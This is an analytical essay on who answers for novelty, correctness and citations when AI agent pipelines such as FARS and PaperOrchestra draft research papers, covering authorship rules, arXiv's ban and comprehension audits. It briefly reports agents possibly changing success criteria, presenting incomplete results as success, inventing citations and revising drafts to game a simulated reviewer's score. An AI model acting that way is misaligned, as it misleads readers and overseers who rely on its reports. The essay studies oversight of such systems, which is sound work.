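# Human responsibility for novelty, correctness and citations when AI agents draft research papers

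## How an AI pipeline turns a research objective into a paper

An AI research pipeline is a system of AI agents that takes a research objective through several stages to a manuscript. An agent here is a language model that can plan several steps, use tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, and act on the results. Until about 2024, researchers mostly used language models for single tasks such as finding papers, fixing code or polishing prose. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey that covers work up to June 2026, dates the change to 2024, when the first systems went from idea to experiment to write-up in one automatic run.

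Readers of a scientific paper trust that its result is new and correct, that its citations are real and support the text, and that it deserved to be published. In ordinary research, the people who did the work are responsible for all of this by default. When AI agents did most of the work, it is much less clear who should take responsibility, or who is able to.

### How far the systems have got

The best-known pipeline is the AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several university partners. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, Nature, March 2026) describes it. The pipeline covers only machine learning, where experiments usually run entirely on a computer. Kong and colleagues put the cost at roughly $15 per paper.

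The largest public run so far belongs to FARS, the Fully Automated Research System of the Singapore startup Analemma. According to *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026), a study of how people might oversee such output, the run began on 12 February 2026. FARS produced 166 papers in 417 hours, about one every two and a half hours. Reports disagree on whether it cost about $1,100 per paper or about $1,100 altogether. The primary account settles this: Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, give a total of about $186,000 for computing and model use, which comes to about $1,120 per paper. Krammer (2026), in *What Does It Mean Now That AI Is Creating Academic Papers?*, also has it as a price per paper. (Kong and colleagues report 100 papers in 228 hours, which looks like an earlier count from the same run.)

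Google's *PaperOrchestra* (Song, Song and colleagues, April 2026) automates only the write-up. A person supplies a summary of the idea and a log of experimental results, and agents turn these into a paper. Google's *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) needs only the problem from a person. Given 107 published machine-learning papers as problems, it beat the original method on 86 of them. So "written by AI" can describe a paper whose science is entirely human or one whose science is almost entirely automated.

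### From objective to experiment

One of the nine topics that Analemma gave FARS at the start was memory in AI agents, meaning how an agent stores information and finds it later. In an invented example, this topic leads to the hypothesis that agents answer later questions better if they keep short summaries of old conversations instead of full transcripts.

People still make most of the decisions at the scoping stage. The user of the AI Scientist names a subfield, and the user of ScientistTwo names a problem. Analemma wrote nine short topic descriptions but left the agents free to go beyond them, and 94 of the 166 papers fall outside the nine topics. Analemma also required every project to stay within AI, fit a fixed computing budget and need no human annotation, so this run could not have produced, for example, a study of agent memory that needed people to label the answers by hand.

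The next step is the literature search. In FARS, a lead agent searches open-access papers and public code, while a second agent summarizes the methods, results and limitations of each paper. Together they build a small library of raw texts, summaries and a survey of the field. A person can add papers that the search missed or extend the search beyond open-access work. Kong and colleagues stress that mistakes at this step carry through to later ones, since a competing method that the search misses will also be missing from the hypothesis, the manuscript and the reply to reviewers. For example, if somebody tested summary-based memory two years ago and the search did not find it, the claim of novelty is already false before any code runs.

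The agents then propose hypotheses. For each idea, the AI Scientist writes a title, a reason for pursuing it and an experimental plan. It then searches the web and Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and drops ideas that are too similar to existing work. ScientistTwo gives each idea a novelty score and tries the highest-scoring ones first. In FARS, one agent criticizes weak directions and another accepts a proposal, rejects it or sends it back. After repeated failures, a "circuit breaker" picks the best draft available, so a proposal can apparently become a paper without passing review. A person could step in at this point with little work wasted, because no experiments have run yet, but nobody did in FARS.

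In experiment design, the FARS planning agent turns the chosen hypothesis into a machine-readable plan with five kinds of task: set up the software, run the baselines (the existing methods used for comparison), run the main experiments, judge whether the evidence supports going on, and only then analyse further. Software checks the plan's format, required fields and order, but these checks don't establish that the comparison is fair. In the invented example, someone still has to decide whether the agent with full transcripts gets the same computing budget as the agent with summaries, and which sets of conversations make a reasonable test. Experiment design looks like a weak spot in practice. When volunteer reviewers read the FARS papers, 92.9% of their reviews criticised the experiments. Nearly half complained of too few datasets or too narrow a domain, and 30.1% complained of weak baselines.

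The agents then write code and run it. Tang and colleagues worried that an agent left alone might add experiments nobody asked for, change the criteria for success or present incomplete results as a success, and that these problems are hard to detect when the same agent runs the work and reports on it. FARS therefore assigns one task at a time, and a separate agent compares each execution plan with the original proposal. After the run, the agent that did the work assesses it, and fixed software checks confirm that the output is complete. The system saves code, logs and results as it goes, and these make up most of the workflow record, the material that shows how a paper was produced.

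A complete output can still be wrong. Kong and colleagues cite ResearchCodeBench, a 2025 benchmark in which 58.6% of the models' errors were semantic, meaning that the code ran but implemented the wrong algorithm. Newer models make fewer mistakes than those tested, but a completeness check cannot catch mistakes of this kind. A person who wants to take responsibility for a paper's correctness has to read the code or repeat the experiment independently.

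### From results to submission

The analysis stage determines what the paper may claim. In FARS, an analysis agent links each central claim to the experiments behind it before drafting starts, and a hypothesis that fails can still become a paper reporting a negative result. In ScientistTwo, by contrast, critic agents label each idea good, bad or in need of more engineering, and drop the bad ones. This repeats until enough ideas have succeeded or the system reaches its limit on rounds, and a selector agent then picks the best.

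This is a form of run selection, which means producing several outputs and reporting only the chosen ones. Human researchers do it too. But the best of many attempts on one benchmark tends to look better than it is because some of its lead is luck, so readers need to know how many attempts there were. A person can still decide at this stage whether to test the best attempt on fresh data and whether to report the others.

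Drafting now needs less human help than any other stage. The AI Scientist fills in a blank conference template section by section from its notes and plots. FARS drafts in a similar way and then compares the numbers in the text with the saved results. PaperOrchestra writes an outline, makes the figures, reviews the literature, writes the remaining sections and revises. A person may still decide how strongly to word the claims and which limitations to admit. FARS reviewers scored presentation higher than soundness or contribution, so good prose is little evidence that the research is good.

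Citation checking covers existence (whether the cited work is real and correctly identified) and faithfulness (whether it supports the statement it is cited for). The AI Scientist searches for references over 20 rounds and writes a justification for each one, while PaperOrchestra confirms in a database that each cited paper exists. FARS also checks citations, but 16 of the 282 reviews of its papers describe invented citations. A person can check both existence and faithfulness by reading the sources, but this is slow.

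Most pipelines end with an internal review by another AI system. Lu and colleagues built an Automated Reviewer that combines five reviews into one verdict, and compared its verdicts with real conference decisions. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that a reviewer gets right. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

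That sounds like parity, but the errors run in opposite directions:

| Reviewer | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers (NeurIPS 2021) | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer (2025 papers) | 52% | 17% |

The second row is the worse one for a gate that is supposed to hold back weak papers. An automated reviewer from Stanford also scored FARS's papers higher than the human panel did, with a mean of 5.00 out of 10 against the panel's 3.23. When a pipeline revises its draft until the simulated review comes out well, as ScientistTwo and PaperOrchestra do, the score becomes partly a target and is weaker evidence that the paper is good. A person can ignore the score, read the draft and drop the paper.

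People become involved again at submission. The developers of the AI Scientist picked by hand the three papers they sent to a conference workshop in an agreed trial. Analemma put every FARS paper on its own website but submitted only a small subset to the preprint server arXiv, after what Tang and colleagues call a "minimal human integrity review". The reviewers looked at facts, citations, consistency with the saved code and data, safety-relevant claims and the disclosure that AI had generated the paper. They did not change the idea, experiments or results. Someone also has to choose the venue and decide whose names go on the paper.

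The quality of the resulting papers was mixed. Analemma selected 88 volunteer reviewers, and 55 of them produced 282 valid reviews of 140 FARS papers, with full access to code and logs. On a scale where 6 is the threshold for acceptance, no review gave more than a 6, and 17.7% gave exactly that. Reviewers formally flagged integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers. The volunteers were not an independent conference committee, and the scoring guide did not penalise papers for being short, so the scores may be slightly high. Reviewing took about three weeks, longer than the run itself, and 26 papers never got a reviewer.

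### Levels of autonomy

"Fully automated" covers a range of arrangements. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5, based on how much people intervene in the scientific process.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Performs only the calculations, searches or conversions someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
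| 1: task | Performs one bounded task, such as analysing data | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
| 2: workflow | Links several tasks; may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and intervene repeatedly |
| 3: closed loop | Chooses and runs experiments and updates a model within a set question | Specify the objective, the available actions and the limits |
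| 4: research programme | Forms its own sub-questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports conclusions within a broad field | Specify high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, runs long programmes | Do not intervene in the discovery process |

By these descriptions, FARS is probably at level 4 and PaperOrchestra at level 1. King distinguishes autonomy from reliability and importance. A level 3 system may make an important discovery, and a level 5 system may produce trivial or incorrect work.

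A single autonomy rating for a whole pipeline can also mislead. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, the developers used another five-level scale to rate how autonomously AI worked on each of their own tasks. AI reached level 4 in running experiments but only level 2 in designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. In a pipeline with the same profile, people would be closely involved in the central idea but much less in the code, so they would be much better placed to answer for the idea than for the code.

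### Causing an error, answering for it and getting credit

King's scale measures intervention but does not specify who is responsible for the result. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), another survey, includes responsibility in its levels. At level 2, the AI carries out substantial parts of the research, but people still verify and accept the work and are accountable for it. This arrangement is coherent, but it assumes that the people who are accountable are also able to verify the work.

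People tend to confuse what caused an error in a paper, who is accountable for it, and who gets credit as an author. Suppose the coding agent in the memory example gives the full-transcript baseline too little computing power, so that summaries win unfairly. The coding agent directly caused the error, but the planning agent left the budget unspecified, the reviewing agent let the error through, and a developer decided that the automatic checks would cover only format. Kong and colleagues note that errors from early stages can grow in later ones, so a mistake often shows up somewhere other than where it began. The accountable person must explain the error, correct the paper and if necessary retract it, even though they may not have caused any of it. The FARS integrity reviewers are an awkward case for authorship because they were the last people who could have stopped a bad paper but contributed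 nothing to its idea or results.

King wants every scientific claim to carry a record that distinguishes human from machine contributions. Such a record would help trace causes and assign credit, but it would not determine who is accountable, because that depends on what people agreed to answer for and what it is fair to expect of them. Kong and colleagues want researchers to keep responsibility for judgment, interpretation, experimental design and argument, but "researchers" could mean everyone named on the paper or only those who checked a given part.

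There are three main views of human responsibility for a paper drafted by AI agents. The first is that every signer (a person named as an author, who answers publicly for the paper) is responsible for all of it, whatever the agents did. The second is that responsibility for each part must go to people who can check that part. The third separates two judgments that authorship usually joins, so that readers assess the result on its evidence and the human contribution separately.

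## The view that everyone who signs a paper answers for all of it

Shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several journal papers named it as a co-author. Most publishers and journals responded by barring AI systems from author lists. The main bodies that set publishing standards also made the people who sign a paper responsible for everything in it, including whatever an AI tool produced. Under these two rules, a human always answers for the paper and cannot shift the blame to the tool.

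### Why a tool cannot be an author

Pennock and co-authors (2026) make a detailed case for this view in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in Frontiers in Genetics. They use "AI research agents" to mean tools that can perform research independently. They argue that an agent could do nearly all the work and still not qualify as an author, because nobody can hold it morally responsible.

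If a reader finds the unfair baseline in the agent-memory paper two years after publication, somebody has to investigate and correct the record. A language model can give an account of its own steps, but Pennock and co-authors argue that this is not enough, because the model is not a moral agent. Sanctions wouldn't work on it either, because it has no career or reputation to lose and its developer may have withdrawn it by then.

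Consent is another obstacle, because many journals require every author to approve publication, and Pennock and co-authors think only a morally responsible being can do so. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE, 2023), which advises journals and publishers, points out that AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements.

None of this yet explains why a human should answer for an agent's work. In an earlier essay, *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock argues that a responsible author is mainly someone "authorizing the paper as a fair representation of the evidence", and only secondarily someone who writes the text. On this account, it doesn't matter that no person wrote a sentence of a FARS paper. Signing works like a promise to readers, and people can make promises about things they didn't produce.

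Signing is voluntary, so a person who cannot vouch for a paper can decline to sign it, and a paper that nobody can vouch for probably should not be published. This gives defenders of the view a good answer to the complaint that AI agents produce too much for anyone to check.

Pennock and co-authors say that people who use research agents must carefully oversee and manage them, accurately disclose what the agents contributed, and remain accountable by addressing questions from other scientists and the public. In the memory example, this would mean supervising the experiments while they run, stating in the paper that agents designed and ran them, and dealing with the reader's complaint two years later. Pennock and co-authors leave the obligation to monitor, audit and evaluate the agents' performance as a topic for future research. That is a large omission, because a signer needs to know how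 much auditing counts as careful oversight.

### What COPE and ICMJE ask of authors

COPE holds authors "fully responsible for the content of their manuscript", including the parts an AI tool produced, and "liable for any breach of publication ethics". It also requires them to describe in the paper which tool they used and how.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has more detailed rules. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four criteria:

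- a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data
- drafting the paper or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the published version
- agreement "to be accountable for all aspects of the work"

ICMJE excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. In January 2026, it added a section on AI (ICMJE, 2026). That section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, makes humans "ultimately responsible for reviewing and ensuring the accuracy" of AI-assisted content.

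Under ICMJE's fourth criterion, each author agrees to make sure that questions about the accuracy or integrity of any part of the paper are properly investigated and answered. An author should also know which co-authors are responsible for which other parts, and have confidence in the integrity of their work. So a statistician who signs a clinical trial paper needs to know whom to ask about the laboratory work, but doesn't need to be able to check it.

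This division of labour makes sense among people, but it works badly for a pipeline of AI agents. Under ICMJE's rules, a coding agent can't be responsible for the code it writes, so a human has to take responsibility for the code, whether or not that person has read it.

Approving a finished paper, as the FARS integrity reviewers did, does not meet ICMJE's first criterion for authorship, and neither does general supervision or funding. A fully automated paper might therefore have people who are responsible for submitting it but nobody who qualifies as its author. ICMJE's rules have no obvious provision for such a paper, and a journal that applied them strictly would have to reject it, however good it was.

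The philosopher Neil Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that an AI cannot be answerable for a paper, but denies that the sciences require this of authors. The claim is plausible for large collaborations, where many people sign papers they could not defend in full. Levy describes three options: drop responsibility as a criterion for authorship; keep it and exclude AI, which would substantially change current practice; or require each author to answer only for their own intellectual contribution.

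Defenders of full responsibility can accept Levy's description of current practice and still choose the second option. Signing a paper without being able to answer for all of it did less harm when each part was the work of a person who could explain it. When agents did the work, the signers may be the only people left to ask, and that is a reason to take the norm more seriously than scientists have so far.

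### arXiv's one-year ban

COPE and ICMJE tell authors what they are responsible for but leave most of the enforcement to journals and institutions. arXiv has gone further, and on 14 May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, set out penalties in a thread on X (Dietterich, 2026). He began from the principle that each author who signs a paper "takes full responsibility for all its contents", however they were generated. He attributed this to arXiv's code of conduct, which requires authors to follow arXiv's policies, but the wording comes from its policy on generative AI.

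The process has six steps:

1. A detection algorithm flags suspicious submissions, and readers can file complaints about papers that are already public.
2. Moderators look for "incontrovertible evidence that the authors did not check the results of LLM generation". Dietterich's examples are invented references, a leftover chatbot comment offering to revise a summary, and a note telling the author to replace illustrative data in a table with real numbers.
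3. A section chair confirms the finding, according to the technology news site The Next Web.
4. arXiv bans the authors for one year. By default this covers everyone on the author list.
5. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed venue must accept a paper before its authors can post it on arXiv.
6. Authors can appeal, as Dietterich told Nature in an interview.

The detection algorithm only selects papers for scrutiny, and the penalty depends on what moderators find in the text. According to Dietterich's thread, authors are responsible for any AI-written errors, bias or misleading content, but a ban requires proof that they did not check the output. An ordinary mistake that survived a real check should not trigger a ban. Some reports suggested a broader standard. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026), for example, reported that arXiv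 would ban authors for incontrovertible evidence of any AI-written errors, bias or misleading content.

Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had already punished violations of its code but until recently had no standard sanction for careless AI use. arXiv publicised the new sanction as a deterrent.

As Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, pointed out, Dietterich announced the ban in a post on X rather than on a formal arXiv page. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, has since described the policy to CERN Courier (2026), so it is clearly official. But arXiv's general moderation rules still do not mention the one-year ban, though they already include the monthly submission cap from October 2026. They also include the principle of full responsibility and a warning that arXiv may require some authors to publish in conventional venues first.

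The lack of a formal text matters because the two officials describe the last stage of the penalty differently. Dietterich gave no end date for the requirement of prior acceptance, and the blog Economist Writing Every Day called it "essentially a ban for life" from using arXiv for preprints. Two months later, Sigurðsson gave a milder account, in which suspended authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. arXiv then asks for peer-reviewed work "in a number of cases" and typically lifts the restriction after three such papers.

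### Objections to punishing every signer

The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked Dietterich what would happen if someone put his name on an AI-generated paper without his knowledge and uploaded it. Sigurðsson answers in CERN Courier that joint responsibility applies only if everyone listed has consented. Adding a name without consent is serious misconduct, and arXiv would generally refer it to the person's institution. This settles the principle, but someone still has to find out who consented. Another reply to Dietterich's thread suggested that arXiv ask co-authors to confirm their authorship, which would be a simple fix.

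It is harder to judge a co-author who consented but never saw the unchecked text. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would not suspend everyone on the author list. It would leave the collaboration to find and punish the member who posted the paper without clearance, though arXiv might suspend that person too. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each signer takes full responsibility, because then the number of signers should make no difference. arXiv's exception makes most sense if responsibility depends on whether a signer could realistically have prevented the problem. The same question applies to a member of a four-person team who trusted a colleague with the reference list.

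The best reply is that arXiv's examples need no special expertise to catch. Anyone who read the final version would notice a chatbot's comment in the middle of it, and ICMJE already requires every author to approve that version. The reply is weaker for invented references, which look normal until someone looks them up. Punishing a co-author for missing a chatbot comment seems fair, but punishing one for not rechecking a colleague's references is harsher, because ICMJE lets authors trust their colleagues' integrity.

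A writer for Economist Writing Every Day had a similar worry about honest mistakes, fearing that missing one error could mean permanently losing the ability to post working papers. Sigurðsson replied that some of the rejected submissions are "really really egregious" and that the added penalties are largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying repeatedly. Tay also distinguishes invented references from small errors such as a wrong publication year, which often come from the database and are not arXiv's main target.

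These assurances are reasonable, but they describe how arXiv intends to use the rule, and the rule itself gives moderators more discretion. Dietterich justifies the rule by arguing that if authors miss such simple things, readers cannot trust anything else in the paper. A note telling the author to fill in the real numbers strongly supports this argument, because the results may be fake. One invented reference among sixty is weaker evidence. It shows that nobody checked that reference, and perhaps that an AI tool supplied it, but the experiments could still be sound.

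Minas Karamanis raised the problem of bias in a comment on the physicist's blog 4gravitons (2026), under a post defending the ban. Karamanis accepts that signers are responsible for their references, but expects arXiv to act selectively on vaguer signs of carelessness, warning a well-known professor but banning a less connected postdoc. The blogger agreed that enforcement would be uneven, but replied that nobody could trigger the ban by accident without pasting text directly from a language model. Karamanis answered that many researchers he knows already have a coding agent write the paper directly, without any pasting. Researchers who work this way may never look closely at much of the text they sign. Dietterich conceded that both the detection software and the moderators could be biased, and invited researchers to study this.

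Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, raised another problem, telling Times Higher Education that the number of cases might make the ban unworkable. He relied on an estimate in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) that thousands of manuscripts with invented references will reach arXiv each year. Staff would have to judge each case and handle the appeals. If they pursue only a few, the risk of punishment may be too low to change behaviour. The Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026) reported that nearly 300 volunteers process about 1,000 manuscripts a day for arXiv, and that Dietterich said moderation tools based on language models were still far from deployment.

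Supporters think even partial enforcement is worth having. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin told Times Higher Education that research has many rules and few ways to enforce them, and that the ban is aimed mainly at paper mills, companies that sell authorship and citations. Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science told Nature that he has "informal evidence" that a small number of people produce much of the worst material. If so, a modest number of bans could remove a large share of it. 澎湃新闻 reported that arXiv banned a group of authors in May over invented references, but did not say how many. Natalie Khalil, who runs an AI peer-review company, objected in Nature that banned researchers will post elsewhere. Dietterich replied that this is no reason for arXiv to host their work.

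### Errors that leave no trace in the text

Even perfect enforcement would catch only what moderators can prove from the manuscript. As The Next Web notes, the ban will miss plausible but incorrect claims, fabricated data and fluent papers with no scientific content. It will also usually miss citations to real papers that do not support the claims they are cited for. In the memory example, a moderator could not detect the unfair baseline from the text. The signers are formally fully responsible for it, but this has no practical effect until a reader discovers the problem and complains.

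Pipelines may also remove the evidence the ban depends on. Dietterich treats visible carelessness as a sign of hidden carelessness, which works well when people paste in chatbot output without reading it. But pipelines such as PaperOrchestra already screen out invented references, and a developer could easily add a step that deletes leftover comments. A paper could then pass arXiv's test even if no human had read it. Sigurðsson seems to expect this kind of adaptation, since he told CERN Courier that quality-control tools have a "short useful lifetime" because AI tools evolve and users react to arXiv's measures.

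It is also unclear how much a signer has to check. ICMJE tells authors to "carefully review and edit" AI output, and Pennock and co-authors ask for careful oversight, but neither says whether this means reading the manuscript, reading the code or repeating the experiments. At the pace of FARS, one person signing every paper would have had about two and a half hours for each, working day and night.

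Suppose one signer reruns every experiment and misses a subtle bug, while another signs without opening the file, and both papers turn out to be wrong in the same way. Under the principle of full responsibility, both answer equally for the error, though most people would blame the second far more. arXiv likewise penalizes authors for failing to check rather than for being wrong, but it can tell the two signers apart only if the careless one left something obvious in the text.

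## The view that responsibility must go to people who are able to check

A signature can reassure readers only if the signer could find out whether the paper was right, which takes time, the relevant skill and access to the workflow record. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), who work at a German institute for digital medicine, write in *Research with AI Agents* that "only those who are actually able to check can bear responsibility". They also insist that researchers remain responsible for their results. Both can be true only if somebody makes sure that the researchers who sign are able to check, and much of the disagreement is about who should do that.

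Suppose a postdoc signs the invented agent-memory paper with her lab head and two colleagues, and an outside company supplied the pipeline. As before, the full-transcript baseline had too little computing power, but this time the setting appears only in a configuration file that the company's software does not export. The postdoc reads the manuscript twice, looks up every reference and finds nothing wrong. If every signer is fully responsible, she is as responsible for the error as the other three.

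### The responsibility gap

Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do, so control and responsibility pass from the manufacturer to the operator. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. But when a machine changes its own rules as it learns, the manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour and the operator cannot control it. A responsibility gap arises when "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

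Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) apply the idea to science in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*. They argue that people who lacked training, did not know the tool's limits or could not verify a result "would not be fully responsible" for an error in it. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody bears full responsibility. The postdoc seems to fit their description of someone who is not fully responsible. The company can say that it never chose the faulty setting, and the lab head can say that he never saw it.

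This is probably not a true gap, though. If the company knew that its planning agent often left computing budgets unspecified, it could have foreseen unfair comparisons in general, even if not this one. Before he bought the software, the lab head could have asked what it exports. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* (2025) lists several philosophers who doubt or deny that such gaps exist. The problem in the memory paper seems to be that too many people are partly responsible, rather than that nobody is.

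Matthias also discusses a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but he points out that if there were enough experts to do that, nobody would need the system. The problem is less severe for research pipelines, because a lab often has the experts and uses the pipeline to get more papers out of them. It can choose to produce only as many papers as they can check.

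### Meaningful human control

A more demanding account of control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being "in the loop" is not enough. Somebody who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

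- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts, so that it would behave differently if these were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what it can do, and also that others may legitimately hold them to account for its effects.

In a scientific paper, one relevant reason for including a baseline is to make a fair comparison. So the tracking test is whether the pipeline would have reported no advantage for summaries if summaries had none at equal computing power. It would still have reported one, because the weak baseline would have lost anyway. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background. The pipeline made a similar mistake when it presented a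 difference in computing power as a difference in memory.

The tracing condition fails too, much as it does in one of their military cases. In that case, the programmers of a weapon know its limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training, so nobody has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. In the memory example, the company's engineers know their software checks only the format of an experimental plan, and they expect users to check the science. The postdoc knows she will have to answer for the paper but believes the pipeline has checked the baselines, so the error would get through even if everyone were conscientious.

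Tracing responsibility back to an earlier choice also keeps people from using inability as an easy excuse. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive. Likewise, a researcher who signs a paper knowing that she cannot check it is responsible for that decision, and defenders of full responsibility would agree.

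The two views differ on a signer who made reasonable inquiries but was let down by others. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a pilot who, before relying on a collision-avoidance system, has a duty to check that it will let him do what he ought to do. To check this, he has to trust engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If he fulfilled his duties but they failed in theirs, responsibility for an accident traces back to them.

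### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets blamed after an accident. A moral crumple zone forms when people blame a human "who had limited control over the behavior of an automated or autonomous system". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, it protects the technology's reputation while the nearest human operator takes the blame.

During the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators shut off the remaining pumps because they thought there was too much water. Newspapers reported human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but points out that the plant's managers had ignored a recurring fault for weeks and had told workers to cut corners when testing valves.

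Her other main case, the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, is closer to a research pipeline. Under the certification rules, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. The memory paper likewise passed all the pipeline's automatic checks, so the company's records show a successful run. The postdoc becomes a moral crumple zone if her university disciplines her while the company keeps selling the same version of the pipeline.

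Unlike the Air France pilots, who had a little over four minutes between the first fault and the crash, a signer can nearly always delay a paper or refuse to sign it. This is a good reason to hold signers responsible if they are free to refuse. The lab head is free to refuse, but a junior researcher whose contract depends on a quota of papers may not be.

Elish does not think that every automated system produces moral crumple zones. In the 1980s, software errors in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, caused massive overdoses while the display showed that the patient had received no dose. The press blamed the machine. Elish notes that by the time the accidents became public, months of inquiry had already assigned the fault to the manufacturer. Journals and universities could likewise trace an error through the workflow record before they punish anyone, provided the record exists and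 they can get it.

### Guarantors and tasks that people keep

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an AI validation expert or "AI guarantor" to oversee the AI-assisted parts of a study and take responsibility for their integrity. They reason that researchers differ widely in how well they can validate an agent's output, so the job should go to someone who can do it. In the memory example, a guarantor would have asked for the configuration file and found it missing. But a specialist in validating AI output may not know what counts as a fair test of agent memory, so a guarantor would often need help from the team's subject experts.

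A guarantor also needs the power to stop a submission that the lab head wants to make. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, argue that human approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections to it, request further checks and has the power to override a recommendation. Otherwise the approval step may become "ceremonial", and the person may take the blame for something they could not control.

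Hosseini and colleagues also want laboratories to decide, before they adopt an agent, which tasks they should not fully automate. Decisions about funding and publication are candidates because they affect science and society. Journals and scientific societies could set such limits in their guidelines. The essay also suggests that students and trainees keep some entry-level work, such as experiments on protein interactions or the analysis of qualitative data, so that they learn to think critically. It compares this to schools still teaching handwriting although children could type.

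Lotz and Wenzel point out that people who have never designed an analysis cannot judge whether an agent is doing one correctly. A lab that automates all its entry-level work today may therefore have nobody fit to be a guarantor in ten years. Hosseini and colleagues admit that the long-term effects are largely unknown, and that it can be hard to justify reserving a job for people when a machine does it better. Their examples also would not have helped the memory paper much. The useful rule there would have been to have a person set the computing budget for each method before the experiments started.

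### Testing whether researchers understand the work

People appointed to check work may not understand it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose to test directly whether they do. Their proposal is for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, where AI now writes most of the code. They quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

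An independent auditor chooses a piece of research, studies it and, at short notice, calls in the people responsible for it. In a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes, similar to a thesis defence, they explain without AI help what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one person must give an adequate answer on each important aspect. The team must deeply understand the design, the code's behaviour and the research process, and know the results well, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. After repeated failures, the whole unit can lose its authority to release anything.

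An auditor of the memory paper would probably ask how much computing power each method received and who decided this. Since none of the four signers could answer, the paper would have to wait, even if the auditor had not spotted the error. A comprehension audit still doesn't test correctness, because a team could explain clearly how it divided computing power and be wrong to think the division fair.

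Auditors would examine only a sample. If a share *f* of all contributions would fail an audit, then *n* random audits find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A 99% chance of finding a failure takes 17 audits if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 if only 5% would. Seventeen audits of a batch the size of the FARS run would probably reveal a widespread lack of understanding, but leave about 150 papers unexamined.

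Nobody has piloted the scheme, and Bodkin and colleagues expect it to be hard to extend beyond the leading companies because qualified auditors are scarce. They also respond to the objection that audits would create moral crumple zones, arguing that technical staff are supposed to understand and control their own contributions, that responsibility for understanding is collective, and that the company is not allowed to punish individuals for a failed audit. This reply is good for a company that builds its own tools but weaker for the postdoc, who would fail because another company withheld the file she needed.

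### What developers, employers and funders owe

Developers usually assign verification to the user. The ethics statement for PaperOrchestra, Google's writing pipeline, says that researchers "must retain full accountability" for accuracy, originality and validity, and that "users are responsible for verifying the outputs". This is fair for some of the output, since users can compare the numbers in the draft with their own experimental log.

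Other parts are harder to check. Song and colleagues report that PaperOrchestra takes about 40 minutes to write a paper and that its papers cite 46 to 48 works on average, which is a lot for the user to read and check. They also acknowledge that they have limited control over invented content in the figures, because a separate tool draws them, and they consider fixing this mostly outside the project's scope. A developer who knows about such a weakness should at least warn users at the point where it matters. A general instruction to verify everything is much less reasonable for a pipeline that also designs and runs the experiments, since the user may have no results of their own to compare with.

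Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers must not make it impossible or unduly difficult for users to check whether a system lets them do what they ought to do. By that standard, the company in the memory example failed because its software did not export the configuration file.

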